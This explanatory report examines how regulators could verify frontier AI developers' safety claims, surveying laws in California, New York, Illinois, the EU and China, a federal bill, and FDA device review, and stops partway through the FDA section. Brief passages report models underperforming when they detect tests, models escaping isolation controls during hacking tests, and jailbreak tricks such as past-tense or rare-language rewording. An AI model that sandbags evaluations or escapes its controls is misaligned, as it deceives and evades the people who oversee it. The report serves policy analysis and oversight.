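# Verifying AI developers' safety claims made to win regulatory permission

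## What does a developer claim when it seeks permission, and how can the claim be false?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models, and a single model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering biology questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier as systems no more than a year behind the best, so the models that qualify change as the field advances. Some of these models' abilities are dangerous. A model that can find flaws in software for its owner can also find them for a thief, and a model with enough knowledge of biology to help a vaccine laboratory may have enough to help someone make a weapon.

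A government that wants to limit these dangers can require developers to get a permit before they train, use or release a model. To get one, a developer has to make a safety claim, stating either that the model lacks some dangerous ability or that it has the ability but safeguards limit the risk. Safeguards might include a filter that blocks harmful requests, training that makes the model refuse them, or security that keeps thieves from copying the model.

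The fullest form of such a claim is a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for decades. The developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a regulator approves or rejects it, presuming the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. A safety case must explain why passing tests implies safety, so a list of passed tests is not enough. In one of the paper's illustrations, the system must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The developer argues that the model is too weak to cause such an event and attaches test reports as evidence.

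### Permits and the people who apply for them

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes extending to AI the method that American aviation and drug regulators already use. It calls this approval regulation, meaning any scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. A developer would need authorization before a large training run, and after training would have to show, through experiments agreed with the regulator, that the model meets a list of requirements for release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a slower transition to approval regulation, in which companies at first only notify the government of planned training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval.

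In the United States, a general permit of this kind is still a proposal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has model review processes in place. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that developers would then need federal approval before deployment, and that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. After the Democrats' victory in November, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the bill was gaining support, though it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would back it.

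A regulator that required safety cases now would also be judging documents that developers do not yet know how to write well. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* endorsed mandatory safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. The company also called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors would be hard.

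The regulator would also be judging these claims with less information than the developer has. The developer knows what data went into the model, what went wrong during development and how the model scored on internal tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that much of this never leaves the company. Some of the secrecy is legitimate, since it protects trade secrets and security. Outsiders cannot repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies also keep systems in-house that are more capable than anything they sell. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), the regulator needs facts about these systems' computing power, abilities and use to establish that they fall under its authority, but it cannot demand those facts until it has done so.

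One response is to rely on the developer's knowledge and check it. Under California's frontier AI law, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies gain the power to verify what they say. How much verification that takes depends on how a claim can be false.

### Four ways a claim can be wrong

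In an invented example, a developer applies for a permit and writes, "Our filter blocks 99% of requests for help with weapons." The application describes a test in which the filter stopped 990 of 1,000 such requests.

The developer may have fabricated its evidence. Perhaps nobody ran the test, or the log shows 900 blocked requests and someone reported a different figure. The application may still look normal, so to expose the fabrication, a regulator needs the original records, an employee willing to disclose it, or a repeat of the test.

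Alternatively, the test was real and the filter did stop 990 requests, but the developer left out four other tests. In those, it had reworded the requests in the past tense or translated them into languages that were rare in the training data, and the filter stopped only 70%. Bengio and colleagues report research in which each of these tricks got harmful requests past a real model's safeguards. Every sentence in the application is true, but the application misleads the regulator. This is selective reporting, and much of it can happen before there are any results, when a developer decides which tests to run.

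A developer can test a model with its safeguards off, to measure what the model can do, or with them on, to measure what a user would get out of it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that most companies' published safety reports give only one of the two results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, warns about results that come only from models with safeguards on, because they make a model look less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a jailbreak, a trick that gets around the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders who rely on public information usually cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

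Suppose instead that the 99% block rate is accurate and the developer has disclosed every test, but it concludes that the model gives no meaningful help to people who want to build weapons. That conclusion does not follow, because a block rate per request does not establish how much help a determined person can get. If each request has a 1% chance of getting through, and the chances are independent, a person who tries 100 times gets at least one answer with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, so someone who learns from each refusal will do better than this, and someone who keeps sending the same request may do worse.

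Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, complained that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their biology and hacking results, which often looked strong, indicated safety. Results also give poor support for a safety claim when they are compared to a vague standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of a report that describes a score as "above human average" without specifying how expert the humans were.

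Finally, everyone involved may believe the claim and be mistaken. An automated grader might count a request as blocked whenever the reply opens with an apology, even if the reply goes on to give the requested instructions. Or the model might behave better because it can tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have performed below their true ability in experiments. In such cases, a developer can accurately report what it saw and still mislead the regulator. A developer can also sincerely vouch for controls that then fail. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal hacking tests in which the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them, and broke into parts of its own research infrastructure and into systems of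 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

These failures call for different remedies. A careful reader who has only the application can catch a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence, but probably none of the other failures. A regulator can detect selective reporting if it can see every test the developer ran. Even full access to the records won't reveal an honest error, because the records are wrong too, so someone has to measure again by another method. Punishment deters fabrication, but it can do little about mistakes that nobody knows they are making, beyond giving developers a reason to check their work. The boundaries between these failures are not sharp. For example, a developer that suspects its grader is lenient and decides not to check falls somewhere between honest error and selective reporting.

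### Why safety claims run the other way

A company seeking a permit has reason to understate its model's dangerous abilities and overstate its safeguards, whereas with investors it has reason to overstate what its product can do. Most of regulators' experience with false technical claims comes from products that did less than the seller promised. But when a developer falsely claims that its model cannot help with a biological weapon, the model can do more than the developer said.

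Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one. A single successful demonstration is strong evidence that the ability exists. To show that it doesn't, testers must try hard to draw it out and fail, because a half-hearted attempt could fail even if the model had the ability. Stein-Perlman argued that the companies' testing was too weak, so they underestimated their models, and that they shared too little for outsiders to judge by how much. Regulators also cannot rely on complaints to reveal these errors. Customers will report software that does not work, but those who find that a model is unexpectedly good at breaking into networks may not want to report it.

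Claims about safeguards, like many familiar product claims, promise a level of performance. "Our filter blocks 99% of requests for help with weapons" has the same form as "our scanner finds 99% of tumours". A tester can measure the performance, and the claim is false if the product does worse than promised. Older fields therefore offer closer parallels for these claims than for the others developers make. The parallel with the scanner is imperfect because people can reword their requests to get past a filter, while tumours don't adapt to avoid detection.

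Claims about safeguards now matter most. Stein-Perlman reports in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that, until 2025, AI companies said their models had no dangerous abilities in biology. Then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to say that their most powerful models might have them, and based their case for safety on filters that block harmful answers and on security against theft. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, takes the same approach to hacking. The company concluded that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and it tied release to stronger safeguards. Once a developer concedes that a model may have dangerous abilities, whether it is safe to release depends largely on whether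 the safeguards work.

### The regulator's two errors

A regulator that relies on such claims can permit an unsafe model or block a safe one. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, studied the same pair of errors in drug approval. Their example of a wrongful approval is the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 after a trial found twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes. A scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) linked the drug to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. An example of the opposite error is beta-blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients late. One critic attributed more than 10,000 deaths a year to the delay, but Carpenter and Ting caution that this estimate had no rigorous method behind it and that they knew of no replication. Deaths caused by the lack of a product are typically harder to count than deaths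 caused by the product itself.

Stricter rules reduce one kind of error but increase the other. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes this tradeoff for AI in terms of the threshold at which a supervisor steps in. Lowering the threshold lets less danger through but disrupts more safe work. Better information can reduce both errors at once, which is why verification matters.

Carpenter and Ting conclude that a regulator that knows less than the firm can deter the worst products but cannot screen out those just below its standard. In their model, a firm has a private estimate of its product's quality, runs tests whose results are public, and decides whether to apply for approval. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm. In an example with invented numbers, a good product starts with an estimated quality of 0.40, a poor one starts with 0.30, and the regulator requires at least 0.41. If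 each starting estimate carries the weight of ten earlier trials, one successful test raises the good product to 5/11, or 0.45, and the poor one to only 4/11, or 0.36. A second success raises the poor product to 5/12, just under 0.42, which meets the standard. The regulator sees only the test record, so after one success it cannot tell whether the estimate is 0.45 or 0.36, and must infer what it can from the firm's decision to apply.

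In their model, every test is public, which helps the regulator. A frontier AI developer can test in private and submit only the results it likes, so a regulator that relies on submitted results should expect to do worse than in the model.

Later harm does not prove that anyone erred. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* recounts an earlier argument by Carpenter and Ting that a drug's withdrawal is not necessarily a regulatory error if the approval process could not have detected the side effect and the regulator kept looking for it afterwards. Similarly, when a permitted model causes harm, the developer may have lied, or it may have made a mistake that no available test would have revealed.

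### Checking before, punishing after

A government can also let developers proceed and hold them liable for harm later. Shavell, in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would manage to sue, and what each system costs to run. Frontier AI developers know more about the risk than the government does, which favours leaving precautions to them and using liability. But a catastrophe could cause more damage than a developer could pay for, and it is difficult to trace an injury to one company's design choices. Both problems favour prior regulation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both together is generally better than using either alone.

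American drug law moved towards prior checks after a disaster described in *Certified Safe*. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory had tested the medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. More than 100 people died, and no penalty on the company could have helped them. The following year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug.

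Punishment still has a use when developers need permits, because a permit is only as reliable as the application behind it. Unlike liability for harm, a government penalty for a false statement in that application can apply whether or not the model ever hurts anyone.

Medical devices and securities are useful comparisons because each field has long experience with a different half of the problem. Device regulators grant permission in advance, largely on evidence that the manufacturer supplies. Securities regulators mainly police statements that companies have already made to investors.

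## Which laws let governments check or punish safety claims about frontier AI?

As of December 2026, no American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model, but three states have made it illegal to mislead people about a model's dangers. California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. New York passed the RAISE Act, then replaced its text through *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around such laws, which require developers to write and publish safety frameworks. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

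The European Union's AI Act does not require permission either, but it lets officials demand access to a model. China makes many AI services register before opening to the public, mainly to control what the services produce.

| Law | Who must submit what | Permission needed? | Is a false statement an offence? | Who may inspect | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, if materially false or misleading, unless made in good faith and reasonable | Nobody, under the act itself | $1 million per violation |
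| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, with internal-use summaries going to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | No | Same wording as California | No outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (from January 2027, audits from 2028) | Much the same, plus a yearly filing that identifies the company and its owners | No, but a large developer may not operate without the filing | Same wording as California | An outside auditor that the developer hires | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
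| European Union, AI Act | Providers of the most powerful models notify the European Commission, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents | No | Yes, if it answers an official request for information | The Commission and experts it appoints | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China, generative AI measures | Providers of services that could sway public opinion complete a security assessment and register their algorithms | In practice, yes | Yes, for false registration materials | Cyberspace authorities | 100,000 yuan for false registration materials, plus loss of the registration |

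### California's ban on misleading statements

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risk and responds to the risks it finds. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

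Under this law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The list doesn't include helping a human hacker, so the law might not cover a developer that falsely denied its model could do so, even though hacking is now among the abilities that most worry the companies.

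Within that definition, no frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban seems to cover blog posts and testimony to a legislature too, because its wording is not limited to the documents that the law requires.

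The invented developer's application claims that its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with weapons. If the log shows 900 blocked requests and the company publishes 990, the statement is false. If the company leaves out the four tests in which the filter blocked only 70%, the statement is misleading, which the ban also covers. The case is harder if the figure is wrong because an automated grader was faulty, since the law exempts any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold. A developer that sincerely trusted its grader but never had a person check a sample of the grades might meet the first condition and fail the second. The courts will have to decide how much checking is reasonable.

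The act's ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk covers more developers than its penalty does. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty section applies only to large developers. A well-funded start-up that trains a frontier model before it has much revenue is therefore subject to the ban but faces no fine under the act for violating it.

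Developers also write the frameworks that the law holds them to, which gives them a reason to promise little. A violation is much harder to prove if a company commits only to "appropriate evaluation" than if it commits to a specific test before every release. The public also learns very little from a true statement that the company complied with such a vague commitment. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices that California still has to make.

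### How California might learn of a false claim

SB 53 does not authorize state officials to test a model or repeat a developer's experiment. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. This preserves evidence for an investigation, but someone must first have a reason to open one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

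Of these, whistleblowers are probably the most useful against fabrication and selective reporting, because they can know about tests the company never disclosed. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. They may go to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. A false safety claim can violate the act, so an employee who reports one does not have to show the model is dangerous.

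An employee who claims retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who used it monthly updates. Every quarter, they must show the reports to directors and officers, withholding each report from anyone accused in it.

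Earlier versions of the bill were stronger. A California State Assembly committee analysis records amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. The last change matters for verification because outside testers often work under contract and may be the first to see a bad result. Another California Legislature analysis shows that lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

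The first public accusation came within weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, so the Midas Project cannot.

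California has started to build the staff it would need for such a case. The Attorney General plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must publish yearly anonymized reports on safety incidents and whistleblower reports, which should provide the first official figures on how the law is working. New York and Illinois have no enforcement record yet because their laws take effect in January 2027.

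### What New York and Illinois add

New York copied California's ban on false statements and its good-faith exception almost word for word. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and requires frameworks to describe the developer's practices "in detail". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the final version also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what the legislature first passed. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

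The more important difference between New York's law and California's may be who can write rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that the law gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. California's act leaves its emergency office little room to write its own rules. The New York office might be able to specify what a safety report has to contain without waiting for the legislature, depending on how far its authority reaches.

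Illinois adopted the kind of audit requirement that California dropped. It is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028, and according to Latham & Watkins (2026), only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. The engrossed text, which is the version that one chamber of the Illinois General Assembly sent to the other, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the findings. The lead auditor must sign the results, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

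These audits could cover safety claims directly, because they check the developer's compliance with the section of the act that bans false statements. A thorough auditor would therefore have to check whether the company's public statements about risk were true. But the act entitles auditors only to "materials" that they reasonably need, without mentioning staff or systems. An auditor limited to documents could catch a figure that did not match the log, and might notice missing tests, but could not rerun the filter to see whether the grader had miscounted. State officials get the report with the developer's redactions, so they cannot easily check the auditor's work.

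Illinois also has a rule that resembles a permit in form. From January 2027, large developers may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but includes nothing about safety. The penalty for operating without a statement, or for leaving false information in it uncorrected, is $1,000 a day.

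### Inspection in the European Union and registration in China

The EU's *AI Act* (2024) sets stricter duties for general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition. They must also test the model, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks they find, secure the model and report serious incidents. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each such model by the time they release it.

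The Commission can check that report by demanding documents, appointing independent experts and requiring access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider that refuses access, or that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a request, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that believed its answer was accurate can still be fined if it was negligent. The information offence covers only answers to the Commission's requests, so it does not apply to a misleading press release. The Commission has been able to fine these providers only since August 2026, so there is little enforcement history to judge the power by.

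Chinese law comes closer to requiring a permit. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the cyberspace authorities. In practice, companies wait for registration before they open a chatbot to the public. Officials can inspect the service and require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms.

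The assessment mostly concerns content. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies were to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of the model's sampled answers were acceptable. The tests screened mainly for banned political content, discrimination and violations of commercial or personal rights, so a pass gives little evidence about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A company that registers an algorithm with false materials can lose its registration and, in serious cases, be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000. For a large company, losing the registration is a much heavier penalty than the fine.

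### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its July 2026 text combines ideas from the state laws with licensed verifiers and a power to stop dangerous models.

The bill puts developers in tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model. Large developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a framework and hire an auditor each year to check that they followed it. The strictest rules apply to very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

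As in Illinois, a large developer would need a disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, but it would file with the Commerce Department. The statement would again cover ownership and contacts, and the penalty for not having one would be $10,000 a day. Doubts about the model's safety would not be grounds for the government to refuse the filing.

Independent verification organisations, licensed by the Commerce Department, would do most of the checking. Every very large developer would have to retain one. An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer complied with the law, but these verifiers would also have to judge whether the developer's framework and precautions are good enough. They would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those behind models that the company uses only internally. At least every six months, the verifier would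 send its assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. If the verifier learned that something the developer had told the government was no longer accurate, it would have seven days to report that.

Officials could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This is the only power in the bill aimed directly at honest error, because it lets someone repeat the measurements. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended changes that the developer failed to make. The developer would still choose and presumably pay its verifier, an arrangement with a poor record in other industries.

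Verifiers would apply an unusual standard, because the bill defines risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A safety case can instead set a limit on the risk regardless of the benefits. Under the bill, a model that promised enormous medical benefits could pass with a much higher chance of disaster than one that promised little. Developers would therefore have reason to exaggerate benefits as well as safeguards, and verifiers would have to check both.

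The bill's rule on false statements is in one respect weaker than those in the state laws. It forbids a developer only from "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression in its report on a new model, and it includes a good-faith exception. A careless developer that could be liable in California would probably not be liable under the bill. The ban also covers only subjects that the report must address, so it would not apply to a misleading blog post. Very large developers face a stricter rule in the response they file after each assessment, where any material misrepresentation or omission is a violation even if they did not know about it. Fines for either offence can reach $1 million for each day that a violation continues.

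These details matter more because the bill would override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. That might include California's broader ban on misleading statements. Defenders of the ban could argue that obligations already in force are not new. The bill also spares general laws that do not target AI developers, presumably including ordinary fraud law.

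The power to stop a model is the part of the FRONTIER Act most like a permit system, but the bill puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a permit applicant has to convince the regulator that its model is safe. The Secretary of Commerce would have to find that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to show adequate evidence for that finding if the developer asked for a hearing. The Secretary could suspend a model provisionally for up to 45 days before making the full finding, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison. A developer whose safety report proved false would not automatically have to stop, because an order depends on the risk the model presents.

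The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order issued any other way.

### What the developers propose

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, calls for legislation that would go further. It would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and measures to control the overall pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

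The proposed waiting period would give outside evaluators time they currently lack to verify safety claims. An evaluator who finds a bad result a month after release can only report it. If the evaluator finds it during the waiting period, the developer may still be able to fix the problem before using the model to develop its successor. But someone would also have to verify the company's claim that it was not using the model for research in the meantime, and most of the evidence would be in the company's own logs.

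OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed what looks more like a series of permits. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. With a common measure, regulators would not have to rely on each company's description of its own progress.

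Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer could improve its model in ways the measure does not capture, for example through more reinforcement learning, and still truthfully report a score under the limit. Regulators would have to check whether the score still tracked the danger. Even a perfect measure of capability would establish only when a developer has to produce evidence about its safeguards. Judging the quality of that evidence is a separate and harder problem.

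### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect that leading companies ask for rules because rules protect them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Critics worry that an established company can pay for auditors and embedded evaluators and withstand months of delay, while a new competitor may not be able to. Established companies' staff also know the technology best, so officials may adopt those companies' tests as the legal standard.

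One reply is that the existing laws and the main federal bill exempt small companies from their most expensive duties. California's lawmakers raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million when amending SB 53, according to the same California Legislature analysis that records the removal of the audits. The FRONTIER Act uses verifiers only for companies with billions of dollars in revenue, and lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. SB 53 also didn't depend on industry support alone. The California State Assembly analysis lists a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups as supporters, along with Anthropic.

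This answers the complaint about small competitors better than the one about who writes the standards. In California, the changes that removed audits and cut fines helped the largest developers, whoever asked for them. Experts are also so scarce that the same people move between regulators and the companies they regulate. The author notes to *Trust but Verify* by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues show that one contributor has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. None of this shows that anyone acted improperly, but it makes independent testing more valuable, because a regulator that can run its own tests depends less on what the industry tells it. The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly report from Congress's auditors on whether the licensed verifiers are really independent of AI companies.

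### Voluntary commitments in Washington and London

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. According to Amodei, its White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of September 2026, encouraged steps across the industry similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had already promised. The accord has no penalties, and a company that signs it and then misreports what it has done breaks none of its rules. California could still punish the company if someone discovered the false report, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them.

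The British government cannot require companies to submit their AI models for testing. Its well-regarded AI Security Institute has examined many frontier models, but only with their developers' agreement. Google DeepMind did not give it access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, as TIME confirmed in August 2025. *Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons committee report from November 2026, identified the lack of any means to verify developers' safety claims as a gap in British policy. The business secretary opposes mandatory testing, and for now a developer that expects a bad result can keep the institute from testing a model until after its release.

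## How does a regulator check a medical device before it is sold?

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and a device's class largely determines what its manufacturer must prove before selling it. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need only meet general controls, which are basic rules for all devices on matters like labelling and registration. Class II devices must also meet special controls written for their type, such as a performance test. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, Class III devices are those that sustain life, are of substantial importance in preventing harm to health, or pose a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Heart valves and pacemakers are examples.

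Many low-risk devices can go on sale without any review. Most of the others reach the market by comparison with an older device, and a small minority need premarket approval, the strictest route.

### Clearance by comparison

To get 510(k) clearance, a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the US market. Under the test in the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the two must have the same intended use. If they also have the same technological characteristics, they are equivalent. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

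The company sends the FDA a description of the device, engineering drawings, draft labels, a comparison with the predicate and the results of its tests. Most devices need no clinical data. The average submission is about 35 pages long, according to the FDA's *Content of a 510(k)*. FDA staff usually decide within 90 days, using what the company sent. They can ask for more information but do not typically inspect the factory before deciding. For some devices, the company can send its submission to a private reviewer that the FDA recognises.

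Reviewers can judge whether the tests suit the device and whether the conclusions follow from the results. They mostly trust that the company ran the tests as described, copied the results correctly and did not leave out worse results. Between 2003 and 2007 the FDA cleared 90% of 13,199 submissions for Class I and II devices, a figure that *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* takes from congressional auditors. The high rate is weak evidence of leniency, since companies have reason to apply only when they expect to pass.

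A device such as surgical mesh, which surgeons use to support weak tissue, can pass although nobody has tested it on patients. In a hypothetical example, company A was already selling a polyester hernia mesh on 28 May 1976, when the current device law took effect. The law let such products stay on the market without a submission. In 1992 company B cites A's mesh as its predicate and submits laboratory tests of a lighter weave. In 2001 company C cites B's mesh and submits laboratory tests of a new coating. In 2010 company D cites C's mesh and changes the shape. B, C and D have each compared their mesh with the previous one, but no company has run a trial in patients, and nobody has compared D's mesh with A's.

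Small losses can also add up along the chain. Suppose reviewers accept a mesh with 95% of its predicate's strength, because a gap that small is hard to tell from measurement error. D's mesh could then have 0.95³, or about 86%, of the strength of A's. After ten steps, the figure would be about 60%.

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced real chains of this kind. Eleven meshes each had more than 100 descendants, and one of them, a pre-1976 product called Mersilene, had 183. The FDA's website had no safety information on the two oldest meshes and no summaries for six others. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests without details and included no clinical data. The FDA may hold unpublished evidence, so these gaps do not prove that nobody did the tests.

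*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points out that a finding of equivalence supports only the conclusion that the new device is no worse than the old one. If the old device was ineffective, the new one may be too. Loose definitions of "intended use" have also let companies pass off heavily altered and even novel devices as equivalent to established products. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in evidence can spread between AI devices when one serves as the predicate for the next. For example, a company may have measured how accurately its software reads stored scans, but not whether patients do better when doctors use it.

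### When there is no older device

A company with a new kind of device may have no predicate to cite. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* describes another route, called De Novo, which the company can use if general or special controls could make the device reasonably safe and effective. Under a rule from the FDA (2021), the company can apply directly or after the agency has rejected its claim of equivalence.

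A De Novo request must identify the device's risks and explain how the company will reduce each one. For a Class II device, federal regulations published in the eCFR also require the company to propose special controls and explain why they would work. FDA staff assess the device on its own merits, and they may visit test sites and factories before they decide. They still depend on the company to supply most of the data and to disclose the risks it has discovered. A device that passes can serve as a predicate, so later competitors can use the easier 510(k) route.

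### Premarket approval

For most Class III devices, the manufacturer must submit scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The application includes the plans and results of laboratory and clinical studies, any complications, device failures and patient complaints, and tabulated data from every subject. FDA statisticians can use these data to redo the analysis and look for subjects missing from the company's totals.

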